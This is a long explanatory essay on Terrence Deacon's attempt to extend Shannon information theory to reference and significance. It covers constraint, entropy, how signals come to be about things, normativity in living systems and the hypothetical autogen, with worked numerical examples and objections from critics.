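# Terrence Deacon's account of information, reference and significance

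## What Deacon thinks is missing, and how to measure what a signal can carry

Terrence Deacon is a biological anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has written on the evolution of language and on how life and mind could have arisen from ordinary matter. Since 2007 he has argued that the standard scientific measure of information, which the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948, leaves out what information is about (its reference) and what use it is to anyone (its significance). He has tried to explain both in physical terms.

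Deacon asks how the thing a sign represents can have physical effects when it is not present in the sign. His introductory essay *Information or Noise?* gives the example of people who close their windows and shutters after hearing that a storm is coming. The storm is not in the radio or in the sound waves that reach them, and it may never arrive. People who did not understand the language would not close their shutters on hearing the same sounds. Philosophers have long known this puzzle, and Deacon takes his statement of it from Franz Brentano, who in 1874 used the word "inexistence" for the way a thought contains its object.

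Deacon developed his answer over about ten years, beginning with a two-part essay. The first part, *Shannon-Boltzmann-Darwin* (2007), deals with what signals can carry and what they can be about, and the second (2008) with how they come to be useful. He put the central claim most bluntly in a book chapter, *What Is Missing from Theories of Information?* (2010). He argues there that theorists got stuck because they assumed that the content of a sign must be something present before it could affect anything. Since they could find no such thing, they concluded that meaning has no firm ground, or that it exists but does nothing. Deacon proposes accepting that content is absent and asking how a specific absence could matter. *Incomplete Nature* (2011), a book of some 600 pages, extends the argument to the origin of life and to consciousness. *Information and Reference* (2017), which is much shorter,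 sets out the part about reference as a numbered series of steps.

### Constitutive absence

An absence, in Deacon's sense, differs from nothing. The hole at the hub of a wheel, for example, has a location and a size because the wheel around it does.

His most everyday example is a tax return. US tax returns are due on April 15. An unwritten return has no particular significance until that date passes, when it becomes a *missing* return and Internal Revenue Service officials may send threatening letters and contact the taxpayer's banks and credit agencies. The taxpayer has done nothing to trigger this. The officials are responding to the absence of a return, and the return counts as missing only because the law and their office's routines lead them to expect it.

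Deacon calls this kind of background a habit. He uses the word broadly, for anything that takes up some states more often than others, including the tides. He attributes every habit to constraint, a limit on which of its possible states a system takes up. Logan (2012), in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature*, quotes the book's description of constraint as "a way of referring to what is not exhibited, but could have been".

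Deacon uses machines to explain constraint. People usually describe an engine by what it achieves, which brings in the purposes of whoever built it. Deacon would rather describe it by what its parts cannot do. The bolts hold each part to a few of the many movements that the laws of physics allow. When the bolts work loose, the parts move in ways that the design ruled out, and the engine fails. It has lost a constraint, though all the material is still there and the physics has not changed. Deacon credits the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi with this reversal, and thinks it holds for living things as well. After death, chemical reactions that the body had prevented or controlled are free to run.

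Deacon generalizes from such cases to *constitutive absence*, his term for being organized with respect to something that is not present. A shark's shape is organized with respect to the viscosity of water, and a thought is organized with respect to what it is about, which need not exist.

Deacon considers the objection that the office's habit of checking causes the letters, not the missing return, and that this habit is entirely present in rules, records and staff training. He replies that the habit is organized around an expectation, and so around something absent now that helped to form the habit in the past. But if a clerk loses a return that the taxpayer did file, the same letters go out, so their immediate cause must be a blank in the records together with a rule about blanks, as the objector claimed. Part of Deacon's point survives, because nobody could explain why the office has that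 rule without mentioning returns. This point about explanation is weaker than the claim that absences physically act on things, but Deacon seems content with it in 2008, when he writes that constraints do no work, though they are "the scaffolding on which the capacity to do work depends".

Not all reviewers of *Incomplete Nature* (2011) were persuaded that absence is the right idea to build on. Doyle (2012), in a mostly admiring review, objected that ideas need matter to embody them and that an embodied idea is present. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in the *London Review of Books*, granted that George Washington is absent from a thought about him, but could not see what consciousness might be the absence of. He also suggested that explaining a mechanism by its function may not be a causal explanation at all, in which case there is no absent cause to account for. In a 2012 letter answering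 another critic, Colin McGinn, Deacon described the use of "absence" in the book's early chapters as nontechnical and mostly heuristic. The steps he set out in 2017 rely on constraint and do not use the term "constitutive absence". This helps his case because Shannon had already shown how to measure constraint.

### Counting what a signal can carry

Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, and he wanted to know how much a telephone line, or any other medium, could carry. (A medium is the physical thing whose states serve as signals: a wire, paper, air, DNA.) His answer turns on alternatives. A signal can tell its receiver something only if a different one could have come instead, and it tells more the harder it was to predict. Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which of its possible signals a source will produce:

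H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a given signal, and Σ means to add up the results for all possible signals. The term −log₂ p measures how surprising a signal is. A signal with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A receiver learns one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a harbor signals to ships with three lamps, each on or off, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. If all are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/8 and a surprise of 3 bits, so the average surprise is also 3 bits. A sailor could identify the pattern with three yes-or-no questions, one for each lamp.

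Now suppose that the harbor uses only four patterns, and uses some of them much more than others:

| Probability of the pattern | Surprise in bits (−log₂ p) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The contributions add up to 1.75 bits. Four equally likely patterns would have given 2 bits, so the harbor's predictability lowers the entropy by a quarter of a bit per signal. If the harbor showed the same pattern every night, the entropy would be zero. Deacon states the principle as "No alternatives = no uncertainty = no information."

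A received message can deliver less information than the signal can carry. Deacon stresses that the information in a received message is the uncertainty before the message minus the uncertainty that remains after it. In the example of the eight equally likely patterns, if fog hides the third lamp but the sailor sees the first two clearly, the sailor can narrow the eight patterns to two, which are still equally likely. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the sailor has received 2 of the 3 bits.

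The harbor could guard against errors by showing each pattern several times, since the fog may not hide the same lamp every time. Shannon proved that this kind of redundancy can make up for any noise short of total noise. But it reduces capacity, because the repeats take up time the harbor could have used to send something new. Written English also gives up capacity for redundancy. It uses only a fraction of the possible combinations of letters, so readers can spot and correct most typing errors.

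The receiver also limits how much a signal can carry, because it can tell apart only so many states. The most that can get through is the smaller of the two entropies, the sender's or the receiver's. In Deacon's example, a cell reads DNA three letters at a time. There are 64 possible triplets, which would carry 6 bits each if all were equally likely. But the cell uses them to choose among 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a choice among 20 equally likely options carries about 4.3 bits (leaving aside the triplets that mean "stop"). The rest of the variety in the DNA makes no difference to the protein's sequence. A biologist with a sequencing machine can still read it, and can learn more about the organism's ancestry from it than from the protein.

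In each of these cases, the number of bits depends on how the pattern the harbor showed relates to the patterns it could have shown but did not. The bits are not part of the signal the way the glass is part of the lamp. Deacon therefore takes Shannon's measure as support for his own view, since even a measure that ignores meaning depends on something absent. But the unused lamp patterns are possibilities that never occurred, while the storm in the weather report is a thing somewhere else in the world. Calling both absent does not show that they are related. Deacon needs a further argument to get from the first kind of absence to the second, and he looks for it in physics.

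### Why Shannon set meaning aside

Suppose the harbor has a code book in which on-off-on means that there are mines in the channel and off-on-on means that the pilot has gone to lunch. If all eight patterns are equally likely, either message carries exactly 3 bits. Swapping the two meanings would change none of the numbers in the calculation, but a captain who didn't know about the swap might lose the ship.

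Shannon knew that his measure left out meaning. Messages often have meaning, he wrote in 1948, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone company needs the same wire whether its customers are declaring their love or ordering groceries. Deacon does not think Shannon could easily have included meaning, because the same signal can be interpreted in any number of ways. Dirt on a boot may be evidence of the owner's hygiene or of the ground the owner has recently walked over, and the dirt alone does not determine which. To count meanings, Shannon would have had to pick one interpreter and one stopping point in the chain of causes behind each signal, and his measure would no longer have worked for everybody.

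Deacon accepts all of this as engineering. He objects to the later habit of speaking as if the number of bits were all there is to information. Robert Fano, one of the founders of information theory, recalled in an interview that Deacon quotes that neither he nor Shannon had liked the theory's name, because it concerned the transmission of information and information "is always about something". Deacon compares the present situation with physics in the early nineteenth century, when engineers were building working steam engines while many physicists still thought of heat as a fluid that flowed from place to place. No such fluid exists, and it took decades to replace the idea with the concept of energy, which Deacon describes as a relation and not a substance. He expects the concept of information to need the same kind of revision.

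### Two quantities called entropy

Thermodynamics has its own entropy, which Deacon calls Boltzmann entropy after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. It grows with the number of microscopic arrangements a physical system could be in. Gas that fills a room has more of it than the same gas squeezed into one corner, because there are vastly more ways to scatter the molecules through the whole room. Systems left alone drift toward the states that can come about in the most ways, which is the second law of thermodynamics. Deacon illustrates this with billiard balls. The laws of motion allow balls poured onto a table to come to rest in a neat triangle, but so few of the possible arrangements are triangles that it never happens.

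Somebody has to rack the balls to form the triangle. This is work in the physicist's sense, meaning energy transferred to push a system into a state it would not reach by itself.

The two formulas have the same mathematical form, and Shannon apparently took the name "entropy" at the suggestion of the mathematician John von Neumann. Deacon acknowledges that some writers consider the choice a colossal mistake, and the quantities differ in several ways. Shannon entropy counts only the states that serve as signals, usually a tiny share of the states the medium could be in. The molecules in the harbor's lamps have more possible arrangements on a hot night than on a cold one, but the lamps carry 3 bits on both. Boltzmann entropy is also related to heat and energy, which do not appear in Shannon's formula. And Shannon entropy has no equivalent of the second law of thermodynamics, so a harbor that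 favors one pattern will not drift over the years toward using all eight equally. In 2007 Deacon loosely described the Boltzmann entropy of a signal as the probability that the signal has become corrupted, but a probability is not an entropy. In 2017 he was more careful, and said only that physical decay of the medium is a common source of noise.

Deacon builds his account in three layers, each named after a scientist. Shannon's layer is capacity, or how much a signal can carry. Boltzmann's adds reference, because a signal is also a physical state that work from outside could have changed. Darwin's adds usefulness, which Deacon finds only in systems that work to keep themselves in existence, as the products of natural selection do. Deacon likens the three layers, "very roughly", to syntax, semantics and pragmatics, the study of how signs combine, what they mean and how people use them. Each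 layer depends on the one beneath it. For example, a lamp that could never change could not warn a ship of anything.

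## How to tell what a signal can be about

Snow that falls on a still night settles into an even layer. Flakes can land in vastly more ways that look even than in ways that leave a boot-shaped hollow, so such a hollow almost never forms by chance. Anyone who finds one can conclude that something pressed the snow down, and can learn a fair amount about what it was.

Deacon (2014), in *Prolegomenon for a formal theory of referential information*, set out this kind of reasoning as a numbered argument, which he repeated almost unchanged in *Information and Reference* in 2017. He first treats passive media, which stay roughly as they are until something outside acts on them. His examples are rock formations, evidence at a crime scene, experimental data and text. Applied to the snow, the argument runs as follows:

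1. Every signal is a physical state of some medium, so two different signals must differ physically. The reverse does not hold. The flakes can shift in countless ways while the snow still looks even.
2. A medium in an improbable state is under constraint, and by the second law of thermodynamics it takes work to produce a constraint.
3. A passive medium does no work of its own, so the work must have come from outside.
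4. The form of the constraint depends on the form of that work, on what the medium is susceptible to, and on how the two could interact. A boot leaves its tread in damp snow, a vaguer dent in powder and nothing on hard ice. It leaves no record of its owner's hat, which never touched the ground.
5. The medium can therefore be about whatever did the work, as far as the form of the work shows in it.

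In 2007 Deacon described this as a transfer of constraints from one system to another. The sole of the boot holds its shape, and the snow, which could have taken many shapes, now has that one. He defines a constraint by the states that a system does not take up, so he could add that what passes between the two systems "is in effect an absence". This is how he connects Shannon's unused alternatives with the absent thing that a sign represents. Here the unused alternatives are the shapes the snow did not take, and the absent thing is the boot, whose owner has walked on. The work the boot did in pressing down connects the two, because it ruled out the other shapes.

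Geneticists rely on similar reasoning. Mutations should scramble a stretch of DNA over millions of years, so a stretch that stays nearly the same in many species suggests that something has preserved it. Usually this is natural selection, which weeds out organisms in which a useful sequence has been damaged. Researchers can therefore identify sequences that probably have a function before anyone knows what it is. Deacon takes this as a sign that constraint and reference are linked. The example supports inferring an outside influence from an unlikely pattern, but natural selection is not work in the physicist's sense, and researchers don't measure thermodynamic entropy to compare the sequences.

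### Media that are already at work

Some media need a constant supply of energy to stay in the state that makes them useful. A metal detector runs a current through a coil, which maintains a steady magnetic field and often a steady tone. A buried coin conducts electricity, so it distorts the field and changes the tone, even though it does no work on the detector.

Such a medium is far from equilibrium, meaning that a continuing flow of energy keeps it in an improbable state. The coin disrupts the work that keeps the detector in this state, whereas the boot pushed the snow from a probable state into an improbable one. In Deacon's account, the coin raises both the Shannon entropy and the Boltzmann entropy of the medium, while the boot lowered both. A disturbance could be about anything the work depends on, including its supply of energy and materials.

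Deacon thinks living things learn about their surroundings in much the same way. Light that reaches the retina alters signaling that nerve cells were already using energy to maintain. A molecule that binds to a receptor on a cell's surface changes the receptor's shape, which alters some chemistry that was already under way.

Entropy probably doesn't always rise in these cases. If the coin shifts the tone from one steady pitch to another, the new tone is as predictable as the old one. *Steps to a science of biosemiotics* (Deacon, 2015) makes the safer claim that either a rise or a fall in entropy can refer to something, so the direction matters less than whether the medium is susceptible to the influence at all.

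### Silence and noise

A susceptible medium can inform people even when nothing happens to it. A household can learn from a silent smoke alarm that there is no smoke, and scientists can learn from an experiment in which the treatment made no difference. A silent alarm is informative only because smoke would have set it off. Nobody can learn anything about smoke from the silence of an alarm with a dead battery.

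Information does not require a physical event, but it does require a connection through which an event would have had an effect. A boiler alarm, for example, stays silent when the pressure is safe, and its silence is informative. Zhou (2021), in *Structural, Referential, and Normative Information*, builds on Deacon's work and uses this example to argue that information does not require a physical relationship. That conclusion is too strong, because the silence is no longer evidence about the pressure if someone cuts the wire between the boiler and the alarm.

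Shannon's theory covers silence, because silence is one of the alarm's two possible signals. If the alarm goes off on one night in a thousand, a ring carries about 10 bits of surprise and a quiet night about 0.0014 bits, so the household learns a little even from the quiet it expected. A silent alarm is a bigger problem for Deacon's own argument, because if a medium is about whatever did work on it, the silent alarm should be about nothing. Deacon answers that it refers to the fact that no such work has occurred. That is reasonable, but it changes the basis of reference from work that something did to work that something could have done.

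Static in a radio antenna poses the opposite problem, because something arrives and nobody takes it for a signal. Deacon describes how the astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept hearing a faint hiss in the 1960s while using a 20-foot horn antenna that Bell Labs had built in New Jersey for early satellite experiments. The hiss stayed the same when they aimed the antenna at New York City, so the city was not the source. It did not change over time, which ruled out seasonal effects and radiation from nuclear tests. It also remained after they chased off the pigeons roosting in the antenna and cleaned out the droppings. At nearby Princeton, the physicist Robert Dicke had predicted that heat left over from the Big Bang should reach Earth from every direction, with its wavelength stretched by the expansion of the universe. The hiss fit this prediction. Astronomers now call it the cosmic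 microwave background, and Penzias and Wilson won a Nobel Prize for finding it.

Their checks worked like the silent alarm. The hiss would have changed if the city or the pigeons had caused it, so the lack of change was informative. Deacon uses the story to show that the difference between signal and noise depends on what somebody is trying to find out. A person repairing a cell phone, for example, can use the noise to locate the fault.

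However, the hiss does not fit the rule Deacon gave in 2007. He wrote that an antenna's own circuits can be expected to produce random static, and that a departure from randomness would point to an outside influence. The microwave background is also random static. It stood out because there was more of it than the equipment should have produced, and Penzias and Wilson could know this only because they understood their antenna so well.

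### What a trace leaves open

Deacon imagines a detective who finds muddy footprints on a rug. The mud alone does not settle what it is evidence of, and other marks in the room may have nothing to do with the crime. Deacon concludes that a trace's causal history limits what it can be about but does not determine it. Zhou makes the same point with a doorbell. A visitor presses a button, a current flows, and pieces of metal strike each other. The sound depends on every link in this chain, yet people take it to be about the visitor. An interpreter has to select one link, because the physics of the bell does not determine which one the sound is about.

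What people can learn from a trace also depends on their tools. A modern laboratory can analyze the chemistry of the mud and sequence the DNA in a hair, which Sherlock Holmes could not. Investigators can now distinguish more of the physical differences in the traces than they could in the 1890s, although the traces contain no more of them. Deacon therefore defines the Shannon entropy of a medium relative to an interpreter, counting only the physical states that the interpreter can discern.

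Information also tends to get lost as it passes from one medium to another, since a series of media can deliver no more than the one with the least capacity allows. The cell's reading of DNA shows how this loss limits what a signal can be about. A DNA triplet can carry at most 6 bits, and the amino acid it specifies can carry at most about 4.3. (If all 64 triplets were equally common, the output would be only about 4.2 bits, counting "stop" as an outcome, because the code divides the triplets unevenly.) Six triplets stand for the amino acid leucine and only one for methionine. A biologist who finds methionine in a protein can normally infer the triplet in the gene, but one who finds leucine still has six candidates. If a mutation long ago replaced one leucine triplet with another, only the DNA is evidence of it, because the mutation didn't change the protein.

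Deacon says in a note that a folded protein has many more distinguishable features than the DNA that codes for it, and calls this an amplification of information. The extra variety comes from the chemistry of folding. It cannot be information about the gene, because no later step can restore a distinction that the cell has already lost. Deacon's remedy for such losses is to interpret the same source in several independent ways, as the detective does with mud, fibers and fingerprints, so that one interpretation can correct another.

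The five steps explain how ink on paper can be evidence of a printing press, but not how the word "storm" can be about a storm. In the weather report, a loudspeaker does the work on the air, and the storm, which may never arrive, does none. Deacon replies that reference can survive a long and widely distributed chain of causes. A forecast does depend on measurements of real weather, so the broadcast is evidence of those measurements, but this does not explain why those sounds mean a storm only to English speakers. Deacon acknowledged this gap in 2007, saying that his analysis covers what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called indexical signs, which refer through a physical connection, as smoke does to fire. In 2014 he wrote that he had yet to distinguish them from likenesses and symbols.

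### Whether the two entropies are really connected

Deacon's *Steps to a theory of reference & significance in information* (2015) opens by quoting the physicist Edwin Jaynes's warning that a shared formula does not in itself connect thermodynamics with information theory. Deacon thinks the physical medium connects them. His crucial claim is that in a simple passive medium, any reduction of Shannon entropy must correspond to a reduction of Boltzmann entropy.

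"A reduction of Shannon entropy" can mean that a receiver becomes less uncertain or that a source has fewer options. When a sailor sees a harbor's three lamps show on-off-on, the sailor's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to zero. When the harbor stops using four of its eight patterns, the entropy of the source falls from 3 bits to 2. Only the harbor's decision constrains the medium. The sailor's uncertainty falls by 3 bits whichever pattern appears, even if all three lamps are off and use no power. Deacon infers a constraint on the medium from the receiver's loss of uncertainty, but gives no argument for that step.

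This matters because the two can conflict. A source with more options can convey more information with each message. Engineers compress messages by removing regularities, and an ideally compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who does not know the code. Deacon suggested in 2007 that a suitable departure from random static might reveal an extraterrestrial civilization, but a civilization that compressed its messages well could broadcast without producing such a departure.

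The 2007 essay also describes Shannon entropy as a probability, the same mistake it makes about Boltzmann entropy. This does little harm to the 2017 argument, since none of its steps relies on the mistake.

A computer memory is a more serious test. A memory cell can be modelled as a particle that rests in either of two identical hollows, the left standing for 0 and the right for 1. Both states have the same energy and the same physical entropy, so the difference between the two messages cannot be a difference in entropy. Deacon could reply that somebody had to set the cell. If the particle could have been in either hollow at first, forcing it into a chosen one halves the possibilities, which reduces the physical entropy and takes work. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that clearing a cell in this way requires a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

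This reply defends only part of the link. Setting the cell to 0 takes as much work as setting it to 1, so the work is evidence that something acted on the cell but not of what it was. And a cell already known to be at 0 can, in principle, record a bit from outside with no net work, because the work was done earlier to clear it. In this respect, a blank memory is more like the metal detector than the snow. It is also unclear whether "could have been in either hollow" describes the particle or only what somebody knows about it. Bawden and Robinson's review of how entropy and information are related, *A few exciting words*, treats the possible subjectivity of entropy as one of its two main issues.

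Deacon can accept much of this. He says he is analyzing reference separately from the energy needed to create or erase bits, and he locates a signal's content in the form of the constraint, such as the tread of the boot or the particular hollow the particle is in. But then the amount of entropy contributes very little to his account. The account rests instead on the claim that something outside the medium made a difference to its state, or would have done so, and this causal claim doesn't need the comparison between the two entropies.

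### Correlation without work

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske published an account of what signals are about that uses no thermodynamics. It does draw on Shannon's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* describes as necessary background. In Zhou's summary, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. If burnt toast sometimes sets off a smoke alarm, the ring alone never carries the information that the house is on fire, even when there is a fire.

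Zhou finds this all-or-nothing condition counterintuitive, because one true message can give more information about a person than another. Zhou proposes a looser condition, under which a signal refers to something if that thing makes the signal more or less probable. The alarm's ring then refers to both fire and toast. Zhou takes the main terms of this analysis from Deacon, but the condition is stated only in terms of probabilities.

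An account based on correlation easily handles some cases that are awkward for Deacon's. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm tomorrow, though tomorrow's storm cannot have done any work on it. Air pressure did the work, and the weather system that lowered the pressure may also bring the storm. On Deacon's account, the reading is most directly about pressure, and somebody who knows meteorology has to supply the connection to the storm. On an account based on correlation, the reading can be about the storm in the same way that it is about the pressure.

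Deacon's account explains why many correlations hold, such as why boot prints go with boots and why snow records treads and not hats. An engineer who needs a new instrument can apply it by looking for a material that the thing to be measured would alter. Dretske and Deacon also differ on where error occurs. Dretske holds that false information is not information at all. On Deacon's account, when toast sets off the alarm, the ring is a real effect of the toast, and the error is in interpreting it as a sign of fire.

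### No measure of reference

Shannon showed how to measure the number of bits a medium can carry, and Deacon suggests a similar measure for reference. His "referential entropy" depends on the number of independent ways outside influences can modify a medium, multiplied by the number of distinguishable states within each. Suppose people can dent, color and magnetize a card, with four distinguishable degrees of each. Taken literally, Deacon's product is 3 × 4 = 12, but the card has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states, which would carry 6 bits if all were equally likely. The formula works if one counts bits instead of states, since each kind of change contributes 2 bits and 3 × 2 = 6. But it is then just Shannon's measure applied to more of the card's physical properties, and it does not show what the card could be about.

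Deacon admits that he has no way to quantify referential capacity, and that "it is not clear what such a measure might consist in". In the same conclusion, he says that the link to work opens reference to "exact formal and empirical analysis". The claim about empirical analysis is fair, because we can investigate what a signal can be about by asking what could have changed its medium and whether the change would have shown. We can often find out by experiment, for example by passing a coin under the metal detector's coil or holding a smoking match beneath the smoke alarm.

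## How to tell whether information matters to anyone

Prying a rock out of the ground leaves a hole in the shape of the rock. The hole meets Deacon's conditions for reference, since outside work produced it and its form depends on the rock, but it may never inform anyone. In the 2008 part of his essay, Deacon concedes that none of the conditions he has given so far distinguishes information from any other physical effect. Something must meet them before it can become information.

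Information matters only if something interprets it. In *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System*, Deacon (2023) gives the example of a fly that senses a footprint in wet sand but cannot take it as a sign of a foot. A person could, but Deacon does not want to explain interpretation by appealing to a mind. Thoughts are also about things, so he would still have to explain how one thing can be about another.

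Deacon starts from a remark by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who called information a difference that makes a difference. To make a difference can mean to cause a change or to matter, and Deacon tries to show how some changes come to matter. He defines interpretation as the process by which a system uses a signal to direct its own work. Only a system far from equilibrium can do work, and that state runs down unless something renews it. A system that lasts must therefore keep obtaining energy and materials from its surroundings. If it obtains them through its own work, a signal that directs that work can help or harm the system. A metal detector also needs a flow of energy, but its owner supplies it by changing the battery, so a false reading wastes the owner's time but doesn't harm the detector.

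### What selection adds

Deacon names this layer of his account after Darwin because he sees natural selection as a counterpart to Shannon's reduction of uncertainty. The variants in a population correspond to the signals a source could send, and the variants that fail to reproduce correspond to the signals that are ruled out. Suppose a population of moths has four equally common wing colors. The uncertainty about the color of a randomly chosen moth is 2 bits. If birds eat all the moths of the two colors that stand out against the local bark, and the other two colors remain equally common, the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. The surviving colors are now evidence of the bark's color. Deacon thinks biologists could in principle use such figures to measure how fast a lineage gains information.

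The moths, not the bark, did the work of growing and reproducing that carried the surviving colors into the next generation. Deacon also thinks noise plays a different role in evolution than on a telephone line. A random error on the line damages the message, but a random mutation may be useful, and later generations then inherit it as part of the message.

The entropy figures alone cannot show that selection has occurred. A small population can lose two wing colors by chance, which also removes 1 bit but gives no information about the bark. Deacon's definition excludes such losses because it counts only variety lost through differences in survival and reproduction. As with the boot print, the cause matters more than the amount of entropy, so a biologist would have to know what caused a loss before counting it as information.

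Deacon also denies that evolution is normative, meaning open to being right or wrong, good or bad, for some system. A harsh winter can be bad for moths but not for evolution, which "just occurs". The organisms it produces can be wrong about things and suffer for it. Deacon (2016) adds in *Reconsidering Darwin's "Several Powers"* that selection accepts or rejects living structures without producing them. Selection needs organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it cannot explain where the first of them came from. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that evolution alone cannot explain what makes something an agent.

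The layer named after Darwin thus combines a history of selection with an organism's present work to keep itself going. Separating the two would give four layers instead of Deacon's three. Deacon considers adding a fourth for a different reason, which is that biological function does not account for how words represent things. He decides against it because he thinks brains repeat the same three layers inside an organism that already has them. Zhou avoids the ambiguity in "Darwin" by calling the layers structural, referential and normative, and defining the last by usefulness, whatever its origin.

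### Two ways to catch a mistake

Repeating a signal protects it against noise but does not make it true. If a harbor's crew has chosen the wrong lamp pattern, showing it five times only makes the wrong message easier to read. Deacon describes two ways to check whether a message is true.

One check is to compare independent sources. Suppose three witnesses saw which of two cars ran a red light, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If two of them only repeat what the third told them, the figure stays at 80 percent. Agreement is evidence only when the sources could have disagreed. This check therefore needs variety among the sources, whereas the check for noise needs repetition. Deacon points out that propagandists and confidence tricksters exploit this by making one source look like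 several.

The other way is to act on a message and see what happens. Deacon's example is a set of instructions mistranslated into correct English. No misspelling reveals the error, but anyone who follows the instructions will find that something does not work as described. The police do the same in a sting operation, when they act as though a business is corrupt and watch how its managers respond.

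Inherited information gets only the second kind of check. A body that grew according to its genes in effect relies on conditions resembling those its ancestors survived. There is no separate description of the environment to compare with the genes, and organisms that fail leave no record of what went wrong.

### The trees beside the streetlamp

Deacon once worked in an office near a group of trees of the same species. Every year, the few that stood close to an automatic streetlamp and the building's ventilation exhaust changed color and dropped their leaves much later than the others. Deciduous trees respond to shorter days and falling temperatures, which normally come before winter. Deacon suggests that the trees by the building may have read their own surroundings correctly, though one could also say that they misread the season.

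The answer depends on what makes an interpretation correct. Deacon contrasts his view with those of the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who in the 1980s developed theories of function and mental content based roughly on natural selection. In these theories, past selection determines what a mechanism is for. Trees drop their leaves when the days shorten because this helped their ancestors survive the winter, so if lamplight makes a tree keep its leaves as though the days were still long, that counts as an error, no matter how well the tree does.

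Deacon objects that this ties information to past conditions. Selection explains why trees respond to light at all, but a tree's response this autumn concerns current conditions. He draws on the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who derives the possibility of error from the way certain systems keep themselves far from equilibrium. The test on this view is whether the response helps the system to continue. Deacon adds that organisms often put old structures to new uses. Feathers first served as insulation, and birds could not have come to fly with them if their original function had determined what they could be used for.

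The exhaust warms the air, so trees that keep their leaves longer because of it may be making good use of the warmth. The lamp adds hours of light but doesn't make the autumn milder. If the lamp caused the delay, and frost killed the leaves before the trees had drawn the nutrients out of them, their response was wrong on both accounts. Deacon does not report how the trees fared. He says only that their response was correct to the extent that the artificial conditions predicted what would affect them, and comparing their growth with that of the other trees could test this.

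Lucky mistakes are harder for Deacon to account for. Suppose a rabbit bolts from the shadow of a toy kite, and a branch then falls where it was sitting. Bolting saved the rabbit, but there was no hawk. Deacon can reply that he requires signs to be reliable, and kite shadows are not reliable signs of falling branches. But reliability takes more than one event, so his account again depends on some history, though perhaps much less than the whole evolutionary past. Deacon accepts that a response can be judged right or wrong both by its history and by its present effect, and that the two judgments may conflict.

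Zhou allows for both by distinguishing a signal's normal use from the use its sender intends and from its actual effect. In Zhou's main example, a person sends a telegram saying "I love you" to someone who is about to get engaged to someone else. If the telegram arrives a day late, the words still have their normal use, but the sender's purpose fails. Like Millikan, Zhou holds that a signal gets its normal use from its past usefulness. By this distinction, the normal use of shortening days is to prepare trees for winter, and the lamp's effect on a few trees is a separate question. On this account, Zhou's doorbell is about the visitor because its designer meant it to announce visitors.

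### The autogen

A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporizing the wax that feeds it. Bickhard uses the flame to show what living things do beyond this, because a flame does nothing to preserve its ability to keep burning. A self, in Deacon's minimal sense, is a system whose work maintains and repairs the organization that does the work. Deacon (2021), in *How Molecules Became Signs*, describes the simplest one he can think of. He calls it an autogen and models it on a virus, except that it needs no host cell. It works as follows:

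1. Two catalysts, molecules that speed up chemical reactions without being used up, each help to make the other out of smaller molecules nearby. As long as these raw materials last, the numbers of both catalysts grow rapidly.
2. Left to themselves, the catalysts would drift apart and the reactions would stop.
3. One of the reactions also yields a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, much as the proteins of a virus do. They do this best where they are most concentrated, which is where the catalysts are making them.
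4. The shell therefore tends to close around the catalysts and keep them together. The raw materials inside soon run out, and the autogen becomes inert.
5. If heat or a collision breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out. Where there are raw materials outside, the catalysts make more of themselves and more shell, and the shell closes again. A bad enough break can produce two autogens instead of one.

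Catalysis concentrates the molecules that form the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts from drifting away. Chemical bonds in the raw materials supply the energy for the autogen's work, which rebuilds the autogen itself, whereas an engine's work mostly moves other things. After many repairs, none of the original molecules may be left, but the constraint that keeps catalysis and shell formation together remains. If the shell breaks where there are no raw materials, its contents disperse and the autogen is gone. Deacon takes this as the simplest case of something being good or bad for a system.

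The basic autogen responds to every break in the same way. Deacon adds a version whose shell weakens as more raw materials stick to it, so it tends to open where there is plenty to rebuild with. Over many generations, selection would favor shells that open at the most suitable concentration. This version meets all three of Deacon's requirements for information, because the number of attached molecules can vary, it depends on what is outside, and the response to it affects whether the autogen survives. The information could also be wrong, since a useless molecule of the right shape could stick to the shell and open it where there is nothing to repair it.

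A third version has a long molecule like RNA or DNA inside the shell. Catalysts attach to it in an order that depends on its sequence, which brings some of them together and keeps others apart. Deacon introduces it because unwanted reactions become a serious problem as a system grows. Five kinds of molecule can pair up in 10 ways, and twenty kinds in 190, and few of the pairings help. A sequence that suppresses the harmful pairings becomes a record of how the system works. Deacon concludes that DNA took over storing information in a system that could already interpret it, and was not the original source of biological information.

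The autogen is still hypothetical. Deacon called it "as yet physically unrealized" in 2021, and in 2023 he had not specified even the general type of molecule it would need. That year he predicted that researchers would eventually find something like it, perhaps in sea water or deep petroleum deposits. He acknowledges that the version with the RNA-like molecule is more speculative than the others.

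### Whether an autogen interprets anything

Froese (2021), in *To understand the origin of life we must first understand the role of normativity*, objects that the autogen would stay inert forever if nothing disturbed it, and doubts that a merely reactive system can have norms of its own. Deacon replies that seeds and spores also wait for an outside trigger, and nobody denies that they are alive. He thinks the source of the energy matters less than the source of the constraints that direct it.

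This is a good answer to the complaint about inertness, but no energy flows through a closed autogen, so it is not far from equilibrium in the usual sense. Deacon counts it as far from equilibrium because breaking it down could release energy, which is also true of a log of firewood. The case for calling the autogen a self has to rest on its ability to repair itself.

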